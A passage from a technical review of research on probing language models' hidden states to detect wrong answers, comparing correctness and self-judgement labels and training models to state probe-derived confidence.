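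| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight transfers, the direction fitted to correctness labels alone scored below 0.5, meaning it ranked errors the model endorsed above truths it rejected more often than not. The confidence interval for OLMo's transfer from films to maths includes 0.5, however. The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight cases.

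As with the negated statements, a score below 0.5 suggests that the direction still carries a signal, but a different one. In conflict cases the model rejects every right answer and endorses every wrong one, so a direction that scores 0.3 at ranking right answers above wrong ones scores 0.7 at ranking endorsed answers above rejected ones. The correctness direction therefore still carries self-judgement, even though Lu built it to hold the verdict fixed.

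Balancing the training data may do little to fix the problem. The correctness direction gives endorsed and rejected answers equal weight, as would a training set where the model endorsed the same share of right and wrong answers. Yet it ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected nearly as often as the direction fitted without verdicts did. The two rates differ by at most about 0.04 in seven of the transfers, and by 0.13 in OLMo's transfer from films to maths.

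One possible reason is that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't capture how confident the model is. Among the answers it endorses, for example, the model may give "Yes" an average probability of 0.95 for the right ones and 0.85 for the wrong ones. Comparing right and wrong answers with the same verdict would then still pick up this difference in confidence. Lu didn't test this, but a developer could by matching right and wrong answers on the exact probability of "Yes".

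The correctness direction usually failed even on the subject it was trained on, so poor transfer is not the whole explanation. On held-out questions from that subject, it scored between 0.219 and 0.483 in seven of eight cases, while the self-judgement direction scored between 0.649 and 0.915 in all eight. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where the correctness direction scored 0.693. So a linear direction can rank conflict cases by the facts, at least in one model and subject. When Lu applied that direction to films, it scored 0.222.

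### Checks on other explanations

Answer length and fluency do not seem to explain the result. Lu removed the part of each score that answer length and average token probability could predict, and the self-judgement direction still transferred better than the correctness direction in all eight cases. The same held in a test that matched conflict cases on length. The difference disappeared when Lu shuffled the training labels or used random directions.

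Token probability carried some information that the verdict lacked. On film conflicts, average token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.546 to 0.692 across the four models. The correctness directions fitted on maths scored 0.167 to 0.300 on the same answers. On maths conflicts, token probability scored below 0.5 for every model. The film answers were only an actor's name, while the maths answers included written reasoning, so these results fit ProbeDrift, where sequence probability worked on short answers and failed on long ones. Internal labels are also not interchangeable, since two of them can disagree about the same answer.

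Lu then applied the directions to two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and a two-option version of TruthfulQA, without fitting anything on either set. In all 16 transfers, the self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 (0.544 to 0.823) and the correctness direction scored below 0.5 (0.206 to 0.487). Some of these scores are based on few cases; Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rejected only 13 right answers on MMLU.

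The direction might represent a tendency to say "Yes" rather than a judgement. To check, Lu asked for new verdicts on the multiple-choice answers using the letters X and Y, and averaged over both ways of assigning them. The self-judgement direction was still ahead in all 16 transfers, though four of the confidence intervals included zero. Even so, the signal could represent commitment to an answer, or familiarity with it, rather than an assessment of whether it is right.

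### Correctness information that remains

Conflict cases show which signal is stronger, but a weaker one can go unnoticed. Lu also used all four groups to estimate how much each transferred score changed with correctness and with the verdict, comparing answers to the same question. For the correctness direction, the score was roughly 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, averaged over the two verdicts, and 0.7 to 1.4 higher for endorsed answers than for rejected ones. Some correctness information therefore transfers, but self-judgement has a larger effect.

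How much this remaining information helps a monitor depends on how often each kind of conflict occurs in ordinary use, which Lu's selected sample can't show. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, offer one estimate. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of 7,227 TriviaQA questions correctly, and when asked to check its answers it endorsed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Per 1,000 answers, that makes:

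- 740 endorsed truths
- 15 rejected truths
- 167 endorsed errors
- 78 rejected errors

About 18% of the answers are conflict cases, and nearly all of these are endorsed errors. A probe that read the verdict perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.65 for detecting errors and would miss 167 of the 245 errors. Rejected truths are so rare that ranking them correctly would hardly improve the monitor. The most important comparison in this setting is between endorsed errors and endorsed truths, which the verdict does not help distinguish.

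In a rough calculation from Lu's estimates, the transferred correctness direction scored right answers higher than wrong ones in all eight transfers, among answers the model endorsed. The gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.53 standard deviations. The smallest gap would be useless to a monitor, but the largest would let it catch some of the errors the model endorses.

### Limits of the experiment

Lu's results cover only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and only pairs of answers where the model was confident in its verdict on both. They exclude questions that a model always gets wrong, perhaps because it learned a falsehood. This filtering also removed many answers from some models, leaving only 362 of OLMo's 1,584 mathematics pairs.

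Lu's directions are differences between averages, a simple kind of linear probe. Lu did not test logistic regression, which can give less weight to entries that carry self-judgement if that helps predict correctness, or a nonlinear probe, which could treat endorsed and rejected answers differently. Azizian and colleagues used fitted correctness probes and also found poor transfer between dissimilar tasks, but they did not separate answers by whether the model endorsed them.

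The study is also correlational. Lu did not test whether shifting the hidden states along either direction changes the model's verdicts or answers, so the self-judgement direction may correlate with the verdicts without causing them.

Grading mistakes are a further concern because they collect in the conflict groups. If the grader marks an endorsed truth as wrong, it is counted as an endorsed error, and a good correctness probe that ranks it highly will appear to track the model's verdict rather than correctness. Qwen2.5-7B had 769 endorsed truths and 370 endorsed errors on films. If name matching had failed for 5% of the endorsed right answers, about 40 of the 370 would really be right. That isn't enough to explain the result, because even if all 40 ranked above every rejected truth, the correctness direction from maths would still place the other endorsed errors above rejected truths in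 about 66% of pairs.

### Separate features for uncertainty and error

Lu's correctness direction might fail because the model represents correctness in a form that group averages blur. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a finer-grained representation using sparse autoencoders, which break each hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

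They also crossed correctness with a measure of the model's confidence, but they took the entropy of its probabilities for the four options instead of asking for a verdict. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. They then sorted the features that were more active on uncertain or wrong answers:

- Uncertainty features were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones. Llama had 700.
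- Incorrectness features were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. Llama had 255.
- Mixed features passed both tests. Llama had 102.

Classifiers that used the incorrectness features to predict correctness scored near chance at every layer, although those features should contain any useful signal of error that the model has separate from its uncertainty. Three mixed features from layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 from the model's output entropy.

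Patel and colleagues also set features to zero and let the model continue. Removing an incorrectness feature lowered Llama's accuracy by an average of 0.03 percentage points, while removing the most important uncertainty feature lowered it by 10.2 points. Removing 55 mixed features cut the model's uncertainty, measured as average entropy, by about three quarters, from 0.82 to 0.21, but raised accuracy only slightly, from 61.9% to 63.0%.

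This study's results agree with Lu's that the parts of the hidden state that best predict correctness also carry the model's confidence. Unlike Lu's study, it includes an intervention, although the intervention concerns the model's answers rather than its judgements of them.

False positives may also explain the weak results for incorrectness features. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 may have passed by chance, and those would predict nothing. The categories also depend on the thresholds. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label, and most of the others became mixed features. This is some evidence against pure chance, but it suggests that few features track error without also tracking uncertainty.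 The features might behave differently in open-ended answers, which the study did not cover.

### Comparing a model's hidden states with another model's

Another way to test what a correctness probe detects is to train it to predict one model's mistakes from a different model's hidden states. If Llama's hidden states predict Qwen's mistakes as well as Qwen's own do, the probe probably relies on something about the question, such as its difficulty. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues made this comparison in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, and took hidden states at the last token of the question, before any answer.

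On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. The only advantage was a small one for Gemma on factual questions. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe on one model could predict another's success by predicting its own model's success.

Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own hidden states now did better than the other model's on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but not on mathematics. The advantage on factual questions grew from the early layers to the later ones, which would make sense if it reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact.

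The advantage is small. In a version of the test that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as a rival, the three smaller models' own probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. Ashuach and colleagues also report each lead as a share of the distance between the rival's score and 1, from which the scores can be calculated. On TriviaQA, the models' own probes scored close to chance, at about 0.53 for Gemma, 0.50 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen, and the rivals scored slightly lower. The subset also puts the rival at a disadvantage, because any information its hidden states carry about its own success predicts the wrong outcome on every question, so the lead probably overstates how much extra information a model has about itself.

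Ashuach and colleagues, like Lu, found that ordinary test sets can't separate two explanations that usually predict the same thing. Ashuach's team concluded that hidden states hold private information about correctness on factual questions, whereas Lu's correctness direction failed on film facts. These findings are compatible because the private information could be the model's confidence. If Gemma fails to retrieve a fact that Llama can retrieve, Gemma's hidden states may reflect low confidence, which would predict its error better than Llama's hidden states could. Neither study tested whether a model's own hidden states still have an advantage when its verdict is held fixed.

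The two studies also differ in how much question difficulty can help a probe. A probe that reads only the question gives the same score to every answer to it. Lu's samples contain one right and one wrong answer to each question, so such a probe could not tell the two apart. Ashuach and colleagues' probes seem to have relied heavily on familiarity with the subject. When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance on the factual sets, but fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

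### Errors based on real associations

Familiarity doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model can learn a lot about a subject and still get a fact about it wrong. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but is closely associated with Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) proposes that such errors arise in the same way as correct recall and therefore look the same in the model's internal states.

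Researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or birth date. To sort the errors, they stopped the model from attending to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

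Separate tests measured how well detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers:

| Detector | Llama: associated errors | Llama: unassociated errors | Mistral: associated errors | Mistral: unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

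All three detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Training didn't help much with associated errors either. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones. With the same procedure, it refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors.

Part of the contrast comes from the sorting rule. An error counts as associated if it depends on the person's name more than the average correct answer does, so associated errors are bound to resemble correct answers in some respects. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but note that changing the hidden states at other positions also affected associated errors and correct answers alike.

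Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors about the best-known people, whom users probably ask about most. A test set full of obscure names would therefore make a monitor look better than it is.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. This is close to Lu's conclusion, and many endorsed errors may be associated errors, although Cheang and colleagues didn't ask the models for verdicts. But recall can't fully explain Lu's signal, because the self-judgement direction also transferred between films and mathematics, and working out a sum doesn't depend on recalling facts about a person.

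The table also gives some support for correctness labels. On Llama's associated errors, the correctness probe scored 0.69, compared with 0.62 for agreement among samples and chance for answer probability. On Mistral, the probe's lead over sampling was only about 0.01. Either Llama's hidden states hold a little information about truth beyond the model's confidence, or the probe learned a shortcut, such as the model being wrong more often about spouses than about birth dates. Scoring each of the four relations separately would help distinguish these explanations.

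### What hidden states add to confidence scores

A more direct test measures how much the hidden states add to the signals available from outside the model. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built an error detector from the text of the question and answer, token probabilities and agreement among samples, then added a correctness probe's score. They used cybersecurity questions with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

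When the models had to recall the identifiers of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, the probe raised AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004. There was little room for improvement, since on Qwen the identifier alone predicted whether it was made up with an AUROC of 0.98. On multiple-choice questions, the probe raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the detector also had Llama's full response. These gains are evidence that the probe adds information about correctness beyond the usual confidence signals, but on the multiple-choice questions those signals did not include the model's own assessment of its answer.

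Smaller comparisons support the same conclusion. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a correctness probe for the code-writing model DiffuCoder scored 0.842, and the entropy of the model's token probabilities scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677, and the probability the model assigned to its finished code scored 0.703.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes for two targets. Hidden states improved on features of the prompt by about 3 percentage points or less when predicting correctness, which was within the noise, and by 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The paper explains that refusing is the model's own decision, so the hidden states must encode it at some point, but they don't have to encode whether an answer matches the facts. The same reasoning would explain why Lu's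 self-judgement direction was more reliable than the correctness direction.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that when a probe compares different questions, hidden states from early in a model's reasoning add little to what question difficulty, answer length and token confidence already predict. They can still separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question. Difficulty is the same for both answers, so this suggests that the hidden states carry some information about correctness beyond difficulty.

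Kumaran and colleagues applied a probe to Gemma's hidden states at the line break just after an answer. For wrong answers that Gemma changed on a second attempt, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for a combination of the model's stated confidence, token probabilities and verdict. The hidden states therefore held some information, missing from the model's confidence, about whether it could find the right answer. However, an AUROC of 0.614 is too low for a monitor to rely on.

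## A less accurate label that trains a better-calibrated model

If hidden states reveal a model's confidence more clearly than the truth of its answers, the most accurate label may not be the best one to train on. Most of the experiments so far can't test this because they changed the probe, its input or the data along with the label. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, came closer to changing only the label. They fine-tuned language models to state a confidence with each answer, using one of three training targets: a correctness probe's score, the model's measured accuracy on the question over 20 samples, or the agreement among its samples.

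### Earlier training on correctness

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues already used measured accuracy as a training label in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They sampled 30 answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and fine-tuned a model with 52 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, the share that were right. On held-out trivia questions, its predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On the school word problems of GSM8K, the AUROC was only 0.624. Adding three other tasks to the training data, but not GSM8K, raised it to 0.752. The broader training also changed the GSM8K predictions from mostly too low to too high.

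The trained model also responded to information in the prompt. Its estimated probability of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. The entropy probe of Kossen and colleagues responded similarly to added passages, so this behaviour isn't specific to entropy labels.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared different learners trained on the same kind of label. One was a probe, a small neural network that read the last layer of an unchanged language model. Another also adjusted the language model through a small set of added weights and gave its verdict in response to a written prompt. Both learned from about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets. When trained on multiple-choice questions, the probe did poorly on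 open-ended ones. The adjusted model transferred well and even beat a probe trained on open-ended questions.

How well correctness labels transferred therefore depended on which model was trained on them. The probe may have transferred badly because of the layer it used, since the last layer also transferred much worse than the middle one in ProbeDrift. It may also have relied mostly on the question. Classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain nothing from the monitored model's hidden states, did about as well as the probe. So did an adjusted model that was given a wrong answer in place of every real one, so it could predict the labels only from the questions.

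### What stated confidence measures

A model can state a confidence without such training, but the number reflects more than the chance of being right. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B produces it. When they replaced the hidden state at the line break after a confident answer with one from an unconfident answer to another question, Gemma's stated confidence fell, though the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. They also blocked attention from the position where Gemma writes its rating. Blocking attention to the question and answer had little effect, while blocking attention to the line break changed about a fifth of the ratings. Gemma therefore seems to assess an answer as it finishes writing it, and to retrieve that assessment when asked.

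The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on token probabilities, so the assessment contains more than fluency. But stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Some of the extra content concerns what the model will do with the answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence, then asked them separately whether to submit or withhold each answer. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, confidence on a labelled scale predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. The probability of the chosen option usually showed no such gap. A gap could appear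 even if confidence reflected only evidence about the answer, because the models might withhold any answer whose confidence fell below some threshold. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that option probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Like the self-judgement direction in Lu's study, stated confidence tracks the model's commitment to an answer more closely than it tracks whether the answer is correct.

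Correctness probes are better calibrated than a model's stated probabilities. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the two ranked forecasts equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76, but the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the directions for accuracy and for stated confidence are nearly perpendicular. Probes need access to hidden states, which users of commercial models rarely have. Xi and colleagues, and Cacioli in *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), therefore trained the model to state the probe's number.

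### Overwriting the stated confidence

Xi and colleagues used two models that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They first trained a linear probe on about 10,000 graded TriviaQA responses, using the hidden state after the reasoning and just before the answer. They then built the training data for the new model, which they call the student:

1. Sample 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions, each response ending with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
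2. Apply the probe to each response, and multiply its probability of a right answer by 100.
3. Replace the stated confidence with this score, both at the end and wherever it occurs in the reasoning. Leave all other text unchanged.
4. Go through the responses to each question, starting with those whose scores are closest to the question's average. Keep the first one whose wording fits its new number, according to a second language model.
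5. Fine-tune the student on 10,000 of these responses. The student starts as the base model, the version that existed before training in instructions and reasoning.

One question was which UK city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990. The reference answer is Glasgow. Qwen answered York with a confidence of 85, after some hesitation in its reasoning. The probe assigned York a probability of 0.665, so the training example pairs York with a confidence of 66. A plain correctness label would have been 0. The student therefore trains on a wrong answer with a fairly high score, and nothing in the procedure marks York as wrong.

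For the other two students, the number in step 2 was the share of the question's samples that were right for one, and the share that gave the same answer for the other. Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning followed the same procedure. The three training sets may still not contain exactly the same responses, because the second model judges the wording against the new number when deciding which responses to keep in step 4.

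### Calibration on new questions

Xi and colleagues tested each student on TriviaQA and on three unfamiliar sets of factual questions: EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified. The new sets are much harder. The original Qwen model answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but only 27%, 44% and 7% of the questions in the other three. A student that learned the typical confidence for trivia would be badly overconfident on them. The calibration errors were:

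| Source of the stated confidence | Qwen: TriviaQA | Qwen: new sets | Ministral: TriviaQA | Ministral: new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.247 | 0.634 |
| Measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.123 | 0.251 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.052 | 0.169 |
| Probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.029 | 0.140 |
| Probe score, averaged over the question's samples | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.031 | 0.089 |

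Training on the probe's score produced the best-calibrated students on both models. The margins of error on the new sets are about 0.01, so the probe's lead is clear, but the small difference between measured accuracy and agreement on Qwen could be noise. Fine-tuning by itself contributed little, since a Qwen student trained on responses with their original confidence still had an error of 0.522 on the new sets.

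Averaging the probe's score over all samples of a question helped further on the new sets, so the probe's lead doesn't come from scoring each response separately while measured accuracy has one value per question. The gain from averaging also makes sense because the probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. Its AUROCs on whole datasets were between 0.70 and 0.95. When it ranked right answers above wrong ones to the same question, its AUROC on Qwen was only 0.65, about the same as ranking by answer frequency (0.64).

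The students differed less in how they ranked answers. On the new sets, Qwen's AUROC was 0.747 when trained on measured accuracy, 0.753 on agreement and 0.783 on the probe's score. The probe's label would therefore help a monitor much less if it only has to pick out the most suspicious answers than if it needs calibrated scores.

### The more accurate label lost

Xi and colleagues also checked how close each label came to the model's true accuracy on a question. They split the 20 samples in half, computed the label from one half and compared it with accuracy in the other, correcting for chance variation in the second half. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared gap) with ten samples was 0.077 for measured accuracy and 0.187 for the average probe score. With one sample, the errors were 0.239 and 0.229, so a single right-or-wrong grade was about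 as inaccurate as a single probe score. Using more samples greatly reduced the error in measured accuracy but reduced the probe's error much less, because the probe's errors are mostly systematic.

The difference was larger on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. As a label, measured accuracy had an error of 0.066, while the probe's score had an error of 0.255. Yet the student trained on measured accuracy had a calibration error of 0.109, worse than the original model's 0.085, while the student trained on the probe's score had 0.023. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test that none of the students had trained on, the calibration errors were 0.130 and 0.058, respectively.

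Grading errors can't easily explain this. On MMLU, a program can read the chosen option, so there is no grader to make mistakes. Lucky guesses count as right answers, but they also count in the held-out half, where measured accuracy was by far the better estimate.

The result also doesn't fit the usual theory of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier argument that a teacher's probabilities are less noisy targets than yes-or-no labels, and that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones. By that standard, measured accuracy should have been the better label. A teacher can also overfit the examples it later labels, a known danger that *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) mentions. The standard remedy is to label each example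 with a teacher that did not train on it. Xi and colleagues did this on MMLU, so overfitting by the probe doesn't explain the result there.

### Separating a label's ranking from its values

Two labels can differ in which questions they place higher and in how their values are spread. The probe's scores are less extreme. On TriviaQA, 42% of Qwen's questions had an average probe score of at least 0.95, while 58% had a measured accuracy that high. To find out which difference mattered, Xi and colleagues trained two hybrid students. Each used the ranking from one label and the values from the other, as in this example with invented numbers:

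| Question | Measured accuracy | Probe score | Accuracy's ranking, probe's values | Probe's ranking, accuracy's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Question 1 has the lowest measured accuracy, so the first hybrid gives it the lowest probe score, 0.2. Its own probe score is the second lowest, so the second hybrid gives it the second-lowest measured accuracy, 0.6.

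The results for Qwen, with the measured-accuracy student retrained for the comparison, were:

| Ranking | Values | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, new sets | Fit to training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | Measured accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.858 |
| Measured accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.872 |
| Probe | Measured accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.903 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.920 |

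The probe's values alone halved the error on TriviaQA but had no effect on the new sets. Its ranking alone reduced the error on the new sets from 0.228 to 0.145, about 70% of the way to the full probe student's error. However, the hybrid with accuracy's ranking kept the responses selected for the measured-accuracy student, and the other hybrid apparently kept those selected for the probe student, so part of the ranking's effect could come from the choice of responses.

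### Variation that the student can't predict

Xi and colleagues attribute the result to what the student can learn. The probe computes its score from the model's hidden state, so the score varies only with information in that state. Measured accuracy also varies for other reasons. For example, two questions may look equally familiar to the model, which has learned the right answer to one and a wrong answer to the other. Nothing in the hidden state distinguishes them, so the student can only memorise their labels, which does not help with new questions.

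The last column of the table supports this account. It gives the correlation between a student's average stated confidence and its training labels on 1,000 questions from the training set. Students whose labels used the probe's ranking reproduced those labels more closely. The account also assumes that the student, which starts from the base model, represents questions in much the same way as the reasoning model that supplied the probe's hidden states. Xi and colleagues say their experiment is consistent with the account but doesn't prove it.

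Random variation in measured accuracy is a competing explanation. With 20 samples and a true accuracy a, the standard deviation of measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/20), which is 0.11 at an accuracy of 0.5 and zero at an accuracy of 0. If this noise were the main problem, the probe's ranking should have helped most on questions the model gets right about half the time. Xi and colleagues compared Brier scores, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). On the new sets, 92% of the improvement from the probe's ranking came from questions the students almost never answered correctly. Questions with an accuracy between 0.35 and 0.65 contributed nothing.

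The same difference appeared in training. Among the 1,000 training questions, 104 had a measured accuracy below 0.05. The student trained on measured accuracy missed its own labels on these by an average of 0.27, and the students with the probe's ranking missed theirs by 0.14. The first student had plenty of labels near zero but didn't learn to recognise which questions had them.

Unpredictable labels probably do further damage because of how fine-tuning works. A language model trained on written numbers learns how often each number follows a given kind of text, then samples from those frequencies. Suppose the model always gets one half of a group of questions right and the other half wrong, and its hidden states can't separate the halves. Measured accuracy gives every question the correct label, 1 or 0. A student trained on these labels will state 100 for a random half of new questions of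 this kind and close to 0 for the rest. Only half of the answers in each group will be right, so its calibration error is about 0.5. The probe labels every question 0.5, which is off by 0.5 each time, but a student that learns to always state 50 from these labels has a calibration error of 0.

Qwen's results on MMLU look like a milder version of this example. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, the measured-accuracy student's stated confidence had a standard deviation of 0.198, compared with 0.088 for the probe student. On questions that the students answered correctly about half the time, the measured-accuracy student's average confidence was 0.495, almost exactly right, while the probe student's was 0.607. But the measured-accuracy student had the worse Brier score, 0.387 compared with 0.276. A student that always stated 50% would have scored 0.25, so the scatter outweighed the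 benefit of the accurate average. Averaging the measured-accuracy student's stated confidence over several runs of the same prompt would show how much of its disadvantage comes from scatter.

### From fine-tuned models to probes

A logistic probe outputs a probability directly, without sampling. If its hidden-state inputs can't separate two equal groups of examples, one labelled 1 and one labelled 0, its average log loss is lowest when it predicts 0.5 for both. Given enough examples, a probe trained on measured accuracy should therefore predict the average of noisy labels rather than reproduce their scatter. For example, Xi and colleagues trained their probe on single right-or-wrong grades, the noisiest version of the correctness label, and its calibration error on EntityQuestions was 0.014.

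*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) relies on the same principle. Its method checks once per question whether two answers agree, instead of drawing many samples, and pools these checks across questions. Each check is a very noisy measure for its own question, but the noise averages out over many questions.

Unpredictable variation can still harm a probe that has too few examples for its number of weights, like the Llama-2-7B probes in the 2024 experiment. By contrast, Xi and colleagues had roughly 10,000 examples for 5,120 weights on Qwen, and penalised large weights. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from hidden states than correctness, which is similar to the learnability account and would matter most for probes like theirs.

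The result also doesn't show that internal labels are better than ground truth, because the probe that supplied the best label was itself trained on correctness. Its score estimates the ground truth using only what the hidden state reveals. A developer who only wants a probe gains nothing by training on that score, because a second linear probe trained on it, with the same hidden states and enough examples, would end up with the same weights as the first. The original probes were also better calibrated on the new sets than the students, with errors of 0.062 against 0.113 on Qwen and 0.100 against 0.140 on Ministral.

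Those figures are good, given that the correctness probes were trained only on TriviaQA. But the new sets also test factual recall, where earlier correctness probes transferred best. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, the Qwen probe still ranked answers well (AUROC 0.864), but its calibration error was 0.398. Qwen answered 94% of the problems correctly, and the probe's probabilities were far too low.

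Another fine-tuning method, ConfTuner, trains on right-or-wrong grades of Qwen's TriviaQA responses. It penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the grade, so when the grade is unpredictable, the model minimises its expected penalty by stating the average grade. On the new sets, ConfTuner had a calibration error of 0.125 and an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.135 and 0.774 for a probe-trained student that started from the same instruction-tuned model. ConfTuner's figures come from a single run, and in 28% of the responses whose reasoning also mentioned a confidence, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points. Even so, correctness labels with a suitable training penalty did at least as well on new data as the probe's scores.

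Agreement among samples is the only purely internal label in the comparison. It did worse than the probe's score on both models, but clearly beat measured accuracy on Ministral's new questions and on TriviaQA for both models. Some of its errors may come from how the researchers grouped the answers. On 13% of the TriviaQA questions, the probe's score was far above the level of agreement. Qwen was right 77% of the time on these, but average agreement was only about 0.38. If all right answers to a question had counted as the same answer, average agreement would have been at least about 0.59, the square of 0.77. The grouping therefore probably separated right answers that differed only in wording, which grouping by meaning is supposed to prevent.

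It isn't clear how much this hurt the student. The paper's main text says that the student inherited the label's error on those questions, but an appendix shows that the student's confidence on them was 0.04 too high, while the label's was 0.38 too low. A student trained on semantic entropy might have done better, but the comparison didn't include one. Its confidence would still have stayed high when the model gave the same wrong answer every time, as happened with all the labels tested here, including the probe's score.

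## Errors the model makes with confidence

Semantic entropy is 0 for an answer that never varies, even a wrong one. An entropy probe is therefore trained with the label "low" for both consistent errors and consistent right answers, while correctness labels differ for the two. How much a developer loses by choosing an uncertainty label depends on how many of the model's errors are consistent and whether a correctness probe can detect them.

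### Two labels in a system that can abstain

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied systems that answer only when a risk score is below a threshold and otherwise abstain. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions without the answer options. Each model answered every question once at a low temperature, and a language model graded that answer. The model then gave ten more answers at temperature 1, which the researchers used to compute semantic entropy. They used 700 questions from each set for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing.

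The team trained one probe on high or low entropy and another on correctness, both on the hidden state just before the answer begins. They also combined scores by feeding two of them into a small logistic regression. The AUROCs for detecting wrong answers were:

| Questions and model | Sampled entropy | Entropy probe | Correctness probe | Correctness probe and sampled entropy | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
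| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.776 |
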